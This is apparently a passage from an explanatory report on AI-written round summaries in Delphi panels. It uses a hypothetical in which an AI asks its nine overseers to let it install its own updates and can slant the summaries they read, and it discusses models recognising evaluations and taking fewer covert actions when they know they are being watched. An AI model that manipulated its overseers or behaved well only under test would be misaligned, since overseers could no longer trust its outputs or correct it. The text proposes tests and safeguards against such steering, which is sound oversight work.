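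The vote limits how much a small effect can do. If the AI could move the overseers' median by five points, about the size of the largest shift in the charity experiment, it would change the decision only when an honest summary would have left the median between 45% and 50%. In the example the median starts at 33%, so a five-point shift would not be enough. The AI would need an effect closer to that of the two-and-two summary, and no experiment has yet tested whether real experts would move that far.

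## Testing whether a summary moved the panel

After the vote, the company that runs the grid might want to know whether the AI's summaries moved its overseers. A facilitator usually knows that the answers converged, the panelists were satisfied and the summary reads well, but none of this shows that the summary was fair.

Answers can converge as much after a false median as after a true one, so convergence does not show that a summary was accurate. Satisfaction does not show this either, since participants in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues reported more trust in the conditions where the facilitator shifted the money. People also misjudge what influenced them. In *First Impressions*, 278 people rated products after reading customer reviews and an AI summary. They consistently rated the reviews as more helpful, although the summaries sometimes moved their ratings more.

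A well-written summary can still be slanted. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) compares two summaries of a news article about mislabelled meat in South Africa. One, by a person, listed the animals whose meat was sold in shops as burgers and sausages. The other, by a model, said that a "growing scandal" had hit the country. Standard measures of summary quality largely miss this kind of change.

Measuring how much a summary steered the panel requires a comparison group, because nobody can observe how the same panelists would have answered if they had read every form instead. Checking the summary's text alone takes less work, but it can only show that the summary might have steered the panel.

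### A group that answers again without feedback

The simplest comparison shows whether the summary had any effect. After round 1, the facilitator randomly selects half the panelists to receive the summary. The other half receive only the question and their own first answer. Both halves answer again, and the facilitator compares how far each half's answers moved.

The test needs a control group because people change their answers anyway. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured opinions on a seven-point scale before and after some participants reflected on an issue with an AI's guidance. Their opinions shifted by 0.42 points on average, compared with 0.24 in a control group. Without the control group, the AI would have seemed responsible for the whole 0.42.

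All the participants then joined group discussions, after which the total shift was almost the same with the AI (0.73) as without it (0.79). A facilitator who compares only the first and last answers can therefore miss an effect that appeared in between. These figures also measure only the size of the shift, so two groups could have moved equally far in opposite directions. A test for steering should record the direction of each shift as well.

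This test can't separate steering from learning, because a summary that passes on a good reason should also move the group that reads it. The researchers acknowledge that their own result could likewise reflect either careful thought or unwanted steering by the AI.

### Two summaries by independent writers

To test whether the choice of writer matters, the facilitator can give the same round 1 forms to two writers who work independently. Both summaries include the same statistics and differ only in how they describe the panelists' reasons. Each panelist reads one summary, chosen at random, and then answers again. Panelists should not know who wrote the summary they read.

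The estimate is the difference in mean change between the groups:

D = mean of [x(j, 2) − x(j, 1)] in group A − mean of [x(j, 2) − x(j, 1)] in group B

If the changes have standard deviation s in both groups, the standard error of D is

SE = s × √(1/n_A + 1/n_B)

where n_A and n_B are the numbers of panelists in the groups. Suppose that panelists rate a statement on a five-point scale, that s is one point and that each group has 25 members. The standard error is then √(2/25), or 0.28 points.

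The smallest effect the test can reliably detect is about 2.8 standard errors. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, and 0.84, for 80% power. With 80% power, if the true effect were this large, four out of five such experiments would produce a statistically significant result.

| Panelists per group | Standard error | Smallest effect detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
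| 25 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 175 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

An effect of 0.8 points is large, since a whole point separates "neutral" from "agree", but much smaller effects can change a panel's verdict. Suppose 15 of 25 panelists (60%) agree with a statement, and a slanted summary persuades five more to move from "neutral" to "agree". Agreement rises to 80% and the statement passes a 75% threshold, but the mean rises by only 0.2 points.

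With 25 panelists in each group, a result of "no significant difference" is therefore only weak evidence that the summary didn't move the panel. Even if the estimated difference were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.55 to 0.55. The grid company couldn't use the test, because splitting its nine overseers into groups of four and five would let it detect only differences of about 1.9 points or more.

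Brookes, Macefield and colleagues (2016), in *Three nested randomized controlled trials of peer-only or multiple stakeholder group feedback*, ran a similar test inside three working Delphi panels, using statistical feedback and no AI. Patients and health professionals rated outcomes that researchers could measure after two kinds of surgery, and facts that surgeons could tell patients before a third. In round 2, the team randomly assigned each person to see ratings from their own group only or from both groups, shown separately.

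The type of feedback made no difference to how many ratings people changed or how far they changed them. But 3% to 22% of the items met the retention criteria in one feedback group and not in the other. Part of this is chance, because any two random halves of a panel will fall on opposite sides of a cut-off for some items. In all three panels, patients and professionals also agreed more often about which items to keep when they had seen both sides' ratings, which is more convincing evidence that feedback mattered. The feedback affected what the panels recommended even though all of it was true. Anyone testing two summaries should therefore compare which statements pass as well as how far the ratings move.

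Dropout can bias the comparison. Meijering and Tobi (2016), in *The effect of controlled opinion feedback on Delphi features*, gave some experts statistics with rationales and others rationales alone. More experts dropped out of the group that saw statistics. If those who left had disagreed with the median, the remaining experts would look more persuaded than the full group was. The facilitator should report how many people left each group and how they had answered in round 1.

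Dropouts also reduce power. Parisi and colleagues calculated that their second study needed 264 groups of three, and they recruited enough people for 265. Only 225 groups finished, because if one person left, the whole group was removed from the data. They did not calculate power separately for the shifts in money.

### Pooling many statements

Most panels rate more than one statement, and averaging across them makes the test more sensitive. The facilitator calculates each panelist's average change over all the statements, then compares the two groups as before.

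The facilitator has to decide which direction of change counts as positive before anyone sees the results. In the grid panel, positive could mean toward the AI's preferred answer on every statement. Without such a rule, a summary that raises answers to some statements and lowers answers to others could show an average change of zero. When there is no obvious direction, the facilitator can test each statement separately, as Brookes and colleagues did. They used a regression that adjusted for round 1 scores and checked whether more than 5% of the items, the share expected by chance, showed a significant difference.

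Pooling helps less when a panelist's changes on different statements are correlated, as they usually will be. Someone who defers to the group on one statement will tend to defer on others, and a single reason may apply to several statements. The earlier formula for the limited value of extra simulated panelists also applies here, with statements in place of people. The table uses it for two groups of 25, again with s equal to one point.

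| Correlation between changes | Smallest detectable effect, 1 statement | 20 statements | 100 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

With a correlation of 0.3, the first 20 statements improve the test substantially, but adding another 80 barely helps. Counting 25 panelists' ratings of 20 statements as 500 independent answers would make the test look far more precise than it is. *First Impressions*, in which each person rated four products, dealt with this problem by using a statistical model that allowed for differences between people and between products.

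The test works best on the change between rounds 1 and 2. By round 3, each group has read a summary of its own members' revised answers, so its panelists have influenced one another. Each group then counts as one observation, however many statements there are.

### When both writers lean the same way

D measures the difference between two summaries, so it can't reveal a slant that both of them share. Suppose one summary moves panelists 0.5 points further toward approval than the full forms would have, and the other moves them 0.4 points further. The expected value of D is then 0.1. Even with 100 panelists in each group, the test would probably miss a difference that small, and a facilitator might conclude that neither summary steered anyone. A large D doesn't show which summary was slanted.

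Two copies of one model are a poor choice of independent writers because they learned from the same data and may both favour the same kind of argument or drop the same kind of objection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar mistakes when they come from the same company or share a base architecture.

Using models from different companies helps, though perhaps not by much. The same study found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasts, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Nobody has shown that slants in summaries are as similar as these errors in answering questions. But *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective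 Opinion* (2026) found that models from several families introduced directional biases when they drafted or improved people's texts on contested topics. Two models biased in the same direction would pass the test.

A human makes a better second writer because a person's habits are less likely to match the model's. But people also tend to drop a reason that only one panelist gave, so both summaries could still omit it.

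### A group that reads every form

Comparing the summary with the full set of forms avoids this problem. One group reads the summary, and the other reads all the anonymous answers and rationales, in a different random order for each reader. Both groups see the same statistics. The estimate is the mean change in the summary group minus the mean change in the full-reading group. It has the same standard error as D, and it measures steering as defined here, including any slant that all available writers share.

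If each member of a 25-person panel writes 80 words, the full set of responses is 2,000 words and takes about ten minutes to read. With several hundred panelists, few would read everything. Those who skim are in effect making their own summaries, so the difference between the groups will partly reflect what they skipped.

The comparison also can't judge whether the steering was harmful, so the facilitator would have to look at which reasons caused the difference.

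Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in an experiment with 144 people on simulated social media discussions, which compared the effects of AI summaries with those of reading the comments alone. Some summaries gave a false impression of balance, which made people change their opinions less. A summary can therefore influence a panel by keeping its members from changing their minds, so the test should detect too little change as well as too much.

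*First Impressions* used a different design, in which everyone read both the AI summary and a set of customer reviews, in random order. The summary moved people's ratings 0.64 points on a five-point scale toward its own stance. The study's statistical model estimated a shift of about 0.9 points when the summary came first and 0.4 when the reviews did, so a summary may influence even readers who have already seen original opinions. The study is weaker evidence about slants that arise naturally, because the researchers had edited Amazon's AI summaries to be almost entirely positive or negative, and in half the cases the summary contradicted the reviews shown with it.

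Another possible reference point is how people's views change when they deliberate together. *DeliberationBench* (2026) tests whether conversations with AI models shift attitudes the way earlier deliberative polls did. In a deliberative poll, members of the public answer questions about an issue, study and discuss it, and then answer the same questions again. *DeliberationBench* included a control group, and a Delphi version would need one too.

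No published experiment appears to have applied any of these comparisons to AI-written round summaries in a Delphi panel of human experts. The tests would be much cheaper to run on simulated panels. Lorenz and Fritz evaluate the quality of their panel's estimates and reasoning but don't isolate the effect of the summary. However, their system can restart a panel from the same point under changed conditions, so they could rerun round 2 with a second summary, with the full forms, or with nothing. This would show how the summary moves simulated panelists, but they seem to defer to the group more readily than people do.

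### Asking panelists to find their own reasons

When a panel is too small for a randomised test, panelists can still check the summary against the reasons they gave. Before the next round, the facilitator sends each panelist the draft and asks whether it contains their reason, which sentence expresses it and whether the wording is fair. The facilitator then counts the missing reasons separately for each side of the question.

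This check detects omissions and distortions that only the person who wrote the reason might notice. In *A Description of Personal Health Information Management Work*, a Delphi study with professional organisers, participants checked the summary of answers to each question and added examples and details. The study shows that the check can fit into an ordinary panel, but not how much steering it prevented.

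In the grid panel, this check could let through the summary that raised the median from 1/3 to 1/2. That summary gave two reasons from each side, omitting two of the four favourable reasons and three of the five unfavourable ones. Five overseers would report that their reason was missing, but the losses would look fairly even, and a facilitator who thinks a short summary has to leave some reasons out might accept it. Panelists also can't judge emphasis from their own reason alone, and someone who finds their reason in the text may not mind that the next sentence dismisses it.

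People outside the panel can rate how well a summary represents their own views, but only the original panelists can report that a reason they gave is missing. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and then rated how well a summary represented it. None of them had contributed to the summary they rated, so their ratings show how well it matched views like theirs. However, a summary could score well by chance on a reason that was not in the opinions it summarized.

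### Tracing each sentence

Someone with access to the forms can check the summary more thoroughly by numbering the forms and recording which ones support each sentence. A sentence that no form supports was invented or inferred. If the summary attributes an objection to "most overseers", they can count the forms that raise it.

This catches false statements, but every sentence in the two-and-two summary would pass. The tracer also has to work in reverse, listing for each form the summary sentence that reports its reason. In the grid panel, five forms would have no matching sentence. The tracer should also compare the reasons with the AI's written case, because an overseer may have taken an argument from it.

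Tracing is worse at detecting changes in tone, because a sentence that turns an overseer's fact into a worry can still be traced to a form. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) classified source texts and their summaries as positive, negative or neutral. For most of the models it tested, 14.5% to 16% of summaries were framed differently from the source. Those models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current models, but the method would work on round summaries.

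Another model could do the tracing, but a person should at least check a sample of its matches. Huang and colleagues include such a step in one of their prompts, where a "judge" receives the summary and a count of the opinions in the source and reports mismatches. Models are good at searching text, but a checker that uses the same model that wrote the summary may miss the same things. Models are also unreliable at judging the overall quality of a summary. In the deliberation study, general-purpose models' ratings did not correlate above 0.4 with human ratings on any dimension.

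### Trial runs with a known balance

A facilitator can also test the model that writes the summaries before the panel begins. The facilitator invents a set of forms, for example ten in favour of letting a system install its own updates and ten against, with reasons of similar length. Independent readers rate the strength of each reason, and the facilitator replaces any that are much stronger or weaker than the rest. The model then summarises the forms. The facilitator counts how many reasons it keeps from each side and how many words it gives them, and notes which side it puts first.

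The facilitator wrote the forms and so knows the correct counts. The test can also be run many times. A writer that opens with either side equally often would have less than a 1% chance of putting the favourable side first in 35 or more of 50 trials.

The test is more informative if the facilitator also prepares a second version of the forms, changing only who would benefit. In one version the system belongs to the summary writer's model family, and in the other a rival company makes it. If the summaries of the first version are more favourable, the writer is probably biased towards its own model family. The trial should also cover several rounds, because *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports an imbalance in the Habermas Machine that appeared only in its revised statements.

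Trial runs measure what the writer does but don't show whether panelists would respond to it. The wording can differ even when the counts are equal, and real panels rarely produce reasons as well matched as invented ones.

### A writer that recognises the trial

The company can learn about the real panel from the trial only if the model behaves the same way in both. A simple bias, such as favouring the longest rationales, will probably appear in both. But a model that is trying to get its proposal approved has an incentive to write a fair summary during the trial if it judges that the trial may be a test.

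Current models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of the two, and the leading commercial models did well above chance. Four open models scored between 0.78 and 0.81 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5. Given one record of each kind, they would rank the test record as more likely to be a test about four times in five. Invented forms could be easy to recognise, because few real panels produce exactly ten reasons on each side, all of about the same length.

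A model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites research that tested models for scheming, or hiding what they are doing from their overseers. Models took fewer covert actions when they reasoned explicitly about being tested, and interventions that removed this reasoning could increase covert actions. Good behaviour in a trial may therefore not carry over to real use, although these experiments weren't about summaries.

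Looking for remarks such as "this seems to be a test" in the model's reasoning isn't enough to tell whether it noticed the test, because it may notice without saying so. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7, which found such remarks in about 9% of the records from one safety evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on another language model, states that the absence of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

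More realistic trials reduce the problem. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, used records of the institute's own work with a coding assistant for comparison, which helps to separate suspicion caused by an artificial setting from suspicion caused by the task itself. A Delphi facilitator could likewise take forms from an old panel, alter a few to set the balance, and run them through the software that real panels use.

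That deals with the setting, but the task may still reveal that this is a trial. A model asked to summarise doubts about giving an AI more freedom could reasonably suspect a test wherever the forms came from. It might also suspect that the real panel is a test and behave well there, but the company can't count on that. A slanted summary in a trial is therefore a good reason to reject a writer, but a balanced one is a much weaker reason to trust it, especially if the writer is capable and has a stake in the result.

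## Ways to limit the summary writer's control

A model can write balanced summaries in trials and slanted ones in the real panel, so a facilitator also needs a panel design that limits the damage a slanted writer can do. The table lists the main measures.

| Measure | Power it removes | Power it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A writer separate from the system under judgment | The proposer's chance to read and select the reasons | The new writer's own errors and habits | A writer who may know less about the subject |
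| Statistics from fixed code | Choosing an average or a label after seeing the answers | The choice and wording of reasons | Almost none |
| Verbatim rationales | Omitting, merging or rewording reasons | Their order, unless software randomises it | Reading time; text that may identify its author |
| Equal space for each position | Giving one side more room | Deciding what the positions are and which reasons fill the space | A tiny minority may look like half the panel |
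| Access to all anonymised responses | Omissions that nobody else can detect | Influence over people who read only the summary | Text that may identify its author |
| Summaries from two models or two opposed sides | A slant that only one writer has | Slants and omissions that both share | Twice the reading |
| Prompt, threshold and stopping rule fixed in advance | Changing the rules to suit the answers | Anything the rules allow | Mistakes in the plan are harder to correct |
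| First-round answers published beside final ones | Passing off convergence as independent agreement | Influence on the vote itself | Less anonymity in a small panel |

### Separating the roles

The grid company should first stop the AI that made the proposal, and any copy of it, from writing the summaries. It should also keep the overseers' forms away from that AI. Otherwise, the AI could revise its written case to answer the overseers' doubts, even if someone else wrote the summary.

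A version of this rule already exists for human facilitators. CREDES, a 2017 guideline for Delphi studies in palliative care, advises a research team with a conflict of interest to let an independent researcher coordinate the study, according to the checklist reproduced in *Are we out of the woods yet?* (Quinlan-Davidson, Cleverley and colleagues, 2025). An independent writer may misread a technical objection, but the overseer who raised it can correct the draft.

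Fixed code can report the statistics, which removes them from the summary writer's control. In the ransom item, a short program would have listed the five estimates without calling any of them notably high. In the grid panel, it would print five answers of 33% and four of 67%. The summary with two reasons for each side would not look suspicious beside those figures, because an equal number of reasons seems to fit a five-to-four split.

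### Sending the reasons themselves

The company wanted summaries to save time, but they save little for a panel of nine. If each overseer writes 80 words, the full set is 720 words, which takes less than four minutes to read at 200 words a minute. A panel of 300 would produce 24,000 words, which would take two hours to read. Its facilitator could instead send each panelist a random sample of 20 rationales, which would take eight minutes. Nobody would choose which rationales each panelist sees, but a reason that only one person gave would reach only about 20 of the 300.

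Limiting the length of comments also reduces how much there is to read. In *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024) limited comments to 300 characters in the first two rounds of a panel of Delphi researchers. A limit that tight can exclude details the panel needs.

In the grid panel, giving each panelist equal space works better than giving each position equal space, because the two-and-two summary already does the latter. Nine reasons of 25 words each make a page that takes about a minute to read, and if the overseers write their own short versions, the summary writer has nothing left to select.

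Larger panels can receive a summary with all the anonymised responses attached. Any panelist who opens the attachment can then point out omissions, though those who read only the summary depend on others to do so. The responses should come first, because in the experiment with product reviews, an AI summary influenced people more when they read it before the original reviews.

Verbatim text can reveal its author. If only one overseer has worked in the backup control room, a sentence about that room identifies her to the other eight. A facilitator who rewords the sentence protects her anonymity but regains control over the wording, so the overseer should approve the new version.

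Auditors need to trace the reasons in a summary to the panelists' forms. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a 2024 reporting guideline for biomedicine, quotes a study in which an administrator knew who had answered but kept the names from the panel and its co-chairs. With numbered forms and a similar administrator, an auditor could check every sentence of a summary against the forms without learning who wrote them.

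### Adding a second writer

Using two models from different companies to write the summaries helps only with slants they don't share, and models share many errors. Writers on opposite sides of the question have better reasons to catch each other's omissions. In the grid panel, an opponent of the proposal would want to include the three objections missing from the summary that gives two reasons on each side, and a supporter would restore the two missing favourable reasons. Between them, the two summaries would probably contain all nine reasons.

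But the supporter and the opponent may both omit a reason that helps neither of them. Suppose one overseer suggests trying the change at a single substation first. The supporter wants full approval and the opponent wants the change rejected, so neither gains by mentioning the trial. The better writer may also win the argument because of style.

Human teams can divide the work without taking sides. *Conducting Delphi Studies*, a set of training slides, cites a Belgian panel on mental health care in which four researchers separately condensed the responses into statements and then agreed on a common list. Two others who had not taken part in the analysis reviewed the whole process. This gives more protection than one person's approval, but it takes six people.

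### Fixing the rules in advance

A facilitator who publishes the prompt, threshold and stopping rule before round 1 can't change them after seeing the answers. But the mediator in the ransom item had a fixed, neutral prompt and still misdescribed the disagreement in its summary.

Consensus rules can also be loose from the start. Quinlan-Davidson and colleagues asked 40 young Canadians to rate recommendations for recovery from the covid-19 pandemic. They decided beforehand that a recommendation would reach consensus if at least 70% of the panel, or of a subgroup such as an age group, gave it one of the top two ratings. In the last round, one recommendation on support in schools and workplaces qualified through three subgroups, and in the youngest of these, three votes out of four were enough. The rule makes sense for finding out what each group wants, but a facilitator who wanted items to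 pass could write a very similar one.

A fixed plan must still allow corrections. If round 1 shows that the overseers understood the question in two different ways, the facilitator should reword it and report the change.

Publishing first-round answers gives readers a reason to ask what happened between rounds, though it doesn't affect the vote. After the summary with only favourable reasons, the overseers would look almost unanimous, but a board that also saw their first-round answers would know that most had started out against the proposal.

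### A person who checks the draft

Many organisations will prefer a cheaper safeguard, in which the model writes the summary and a person approves it. A reviewer who reads only the draft can judge whether it is clear and plausible, and may catch a false statement. Omissions are harder to catch because missing information leaves nothing in the summary to inspect (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*).

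A reviewer has to read all nine forms to notice what the two-and-two summary leaves out. It is probably best to list the reasons given in the forms before opening the draft, then tick off the ones it includes. Approving the RNA study's revised statements was a different task, since a reviewer who deletes a sentence can see what they are removing.

The best evidence on how well reviewers catch errors comes from medicine, where doctors already check drafts written by language models. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which researchers planted faults in AI-drafted messages to patients. The reviewing physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

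Those were messages, not summaries, but the rate roughly indicates what a reviewer might achieve in the grid panel. Suppose the reviewer has a one-in-three chance of noticing each of the five reasons missing from the two-and-two summary, and restores each one they notice. The median falls below 50% only if they restore more objections than favourable reasons, which happens about 43% of the time. The company would still approve the proposal the other 57% of the time.

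An audit reported in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found six omissions and one invention in 50 drafts. The invention described treatment that nobody had given, and five of the six physicians removed it. When the same physicians had written notes by hand, 21 of 36 notes left out the item that the draft had omitted. The researchers take this as a sign that the omitted items mattered little. It could also mean that people and models overlook the same things, in which case a human reviewer would be least likely to catch the omissions that models make most often.

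Doctors notice some gaps in AI summaries in ordinary use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records. The comments were mostly positive, but the inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. Unlike most Delphi panelists, the physicians could compare the summary with its source.

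A facilitator who replaces the model with a person may get less complete summaries. In a blinded comparison, *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, reviewers rated a model's one-line summaries as more accurate and complete than those by physicians. However, a patient's record is a different kind of source from a set of conflicting opinions.

A second model that reads the draft is a weak substitute for a human reviewer. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found that models acting as judges were particularly poor at noticing omissions. None of the five kinds of remedy tested, including new prompts and repeated votes, made the judges reliable enough to use on a single note.

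Programs that start from the source are more promising. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes one that learned from past summaries which sentences in a patient's notes clinicians usually include. It flags any such sentence that a model's summary doesn't cover. Two clinicians reviewed its flags for 25 hospital admissions, and at least one confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary. People can evidently recognise many omissions once they are pointed out. A Delphi version would need a large archive of past summaries, and it might learn to skip the unusual reasons that human writers skip.

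Karkehabadi and colleagues' method needs no archive. It changes one fact in the source but not the summary, then uses a language model to measure how much less probable the summary becomes. For the lorry panel, a facilitator could change "years" to "weeks" in the rationale about grid connections. The summary's probability should fall if it reports the wait and hardly change if it doesn't. Karkehabadi and colleagues caution that the result also depends on wording, so it can supplement a comparison with the forms but can't replace one.

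### Real-time Delphi

A real-time Delphi has no clearly separate rounds. Panelists answer online, see the group's current results and can revise their answers while the survey is open. In *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis*, Steiner describes Durvey, a platform he helped develop. After answering, a panelist can see the group's average and spread, their own position on a chart, and the other panelists' anonymous comments. Software calculates the statistics and shows the comments as written, so nobody has to write a summary.

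The facilitator still decides when panelists see the comments, how often they can revise, and whether results appear immediately or only after a set number of people have answered. The facilitator also chooses the panel, words the questions, closes the survey and writes the report. Some versions let panelists "like" comments, which highlights the popular ones. The majority then selects the reasons instead of the facilitator, and a reason that only one expert knows may get few likes.

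As Steiner notes, people who answer at different times see different results. Suppose the four supporters in the grid panel answer first. The first objector submits 33%, sees a median of 67%, and moves 30% of the way toward it, to 43%. If the objectors had gone first, the first supporter would have moved down from 67% to 57%. A facilitator who can guess people's views could therefore influence the panel by choosing the order of the invitations. Hiding the results until all nine have answered prevents this, but the panel then has a separate first round again.

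Immediate feedback leaves no time for an independent check. If a model writes a running digest of the comments, panelists will read each version before anyone has compared it with the originals. Niederberger and colleagues, who ran a conventional panel, kept each round open for at least four weeks, so an extra day spent checking the summary would hardly have delayed them.

### What reporting guidelines ask for

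Three guidelines cover Delphi studies in health research, and a fourth, COREQ+LLM, will cover language models in qualitative research.

| Guideline | Scope | What it asks about feedback | What it asks about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CREDES (2017) | Delphi studies in palliative care | How researchers processed answers for the next round, with separate results for each round | Nothing |
| ACCORD (2024) | All consensus methods in biomedicine | How panelists received feedback, whether it was numerical or written, and whether it was anonymous | Nothing |
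| DELPHISTAR (2024) | Delphi studies in the health and social sciences | What went back to panelists in each round, in what form and to which groups, and how researchers handled dissent | Nothing |
| COREQ+LLM (in development) | Qualitative research that uses language models | Nothing specific to Delphi in the planned topics | The model's role, access and settings, prompts, validation and steps against bias |

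*Improving the Transparency and Replicability of Consensus Methods* (Rolfe, Winchester and colleagues, 2024) lists ACCORD's 35 items. One covers how researchers processed or synthesised the responses, which should lead a careful team to disclose that a model wrote the summary. But a team could arguably satisfy the wording by reporting a "thematic analysis" without saying who or what carried it out. Other items cover the definition of consensus, deviations from the plan, and any conflicts of interest among the people who ran the study.

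The explanation document goes further and recommends that researchers summarise the feedback or provide copies of it where appropriate. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, the ACCORD developers' own paper, includes the feedback documents they sent to panelists. An outsider who also had the original responses could check such a document for omissions.

DELPHISTAR, the guideline from Niederberger and colleagues' panel, has 38 items, including four on feedback and dissent. The panel required 75% support for each item. Naming the analysis software got 54% in the last round, and making the dataset available got 61%. A team can therefore follow DELPHISTAR without naming the model that wrote its summaries or releasing the responses behind them.

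COREQ+LLM would cover more of this. It extends COREQ, a 2007 checklist for qualitative research whose only relevant item covers the software researchers used to manage their data. In *Extension of the Consolidated Criteria for Reporting Qualitative Research Guideline*, Fehring, Frings and colleagues (2025) argue that readers need to know how researchers used a model and checked its output, not just the model's name. They planned to finish by December 2025. A project abstract, *COREQ+LLM*, describes a Delphi study with 141 experts but still calls the guideline "emerging".

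Even when it is finished, Delphi researchers may not think it applies to them. In Niederberger and colleagues' panel, some experts insisted that Delphi is quantitative research and others that it is qualitative.

Another obstacle is that no reporting guideline for Delphi is widely adopted yet, according to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*. The journal that published Rolfe and colleagues' article has strongly encouraged, but not required, authors to use ACCORD since July 2024. A company may never submit the results of an internal panel, like the one for the grid, to a journal.

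### A protocol for the nine overseers

The grid company can combine most of these measures cheaply because its panel is small.

1. The company appoints a facilitator who gains nothing from either result. The facilitator tests the question on two engineers outside the panel, then publishes the final wording, the number of rounds (three) and the rule that the proposal passes if the final median is at least 50%.
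2. The AI submits its written case, and an engineer who opposes the change submits one of the same length. The AI never sees the overseers' forms.
3. In round 1, each overseer gives a probability and a reason of up to 80 words. They also mark whether the reason comes from their own knowledge or from one of the written cases.
4. A program sends everyone the nine answers, the median and the nine reasons, numbered and in a different random order for each reader. The facilitator removes only identifying details, with the author's approval.
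5. In round 2, the overseers answer again and give the number of any reason that changed their minds. They can send the AI factual questions through the facilitator, who passes the AI's replies to all nine, labelled as the AI's and with the opposing engineer's comments.
6. Before round 3, everyone receives the new answers and reasons along with the original reasons, so that an objection stays in view even if its author has dropped it.
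7. After round 3, the program calculates the median. The report contains the first and final answers, all the reasons, everything the overseers received between rounds, and any departures from the plan.

In the example, the overseers would read all nine reasons themselves, so no summary writer could merge objections for them. They would reject the proposal unless they decided that two of the objections made the same point.

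Each overseer reads up to 720 words before round 2 and 1,440 before round 3, not counting the written cases and the AI's replies. This takes about 11 minutes in total. Reading two 200-word summaries from the AI would have taken about two minutes, saving each overseer about nine minutes.

If the report showed each overseer's first and final answers side by side, colleagues might guess who had changed their mind. To protect anonymity, the report can give the first and final answers in separate sorted lists, while an auditor keeps the forms that link them.

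The AI can still persuade the overseers through its written case and its replies, but they will know that those arguments come from the AI. The company still chooses the overseers and the facilitator, so it could choose people who already agree with the proposal.
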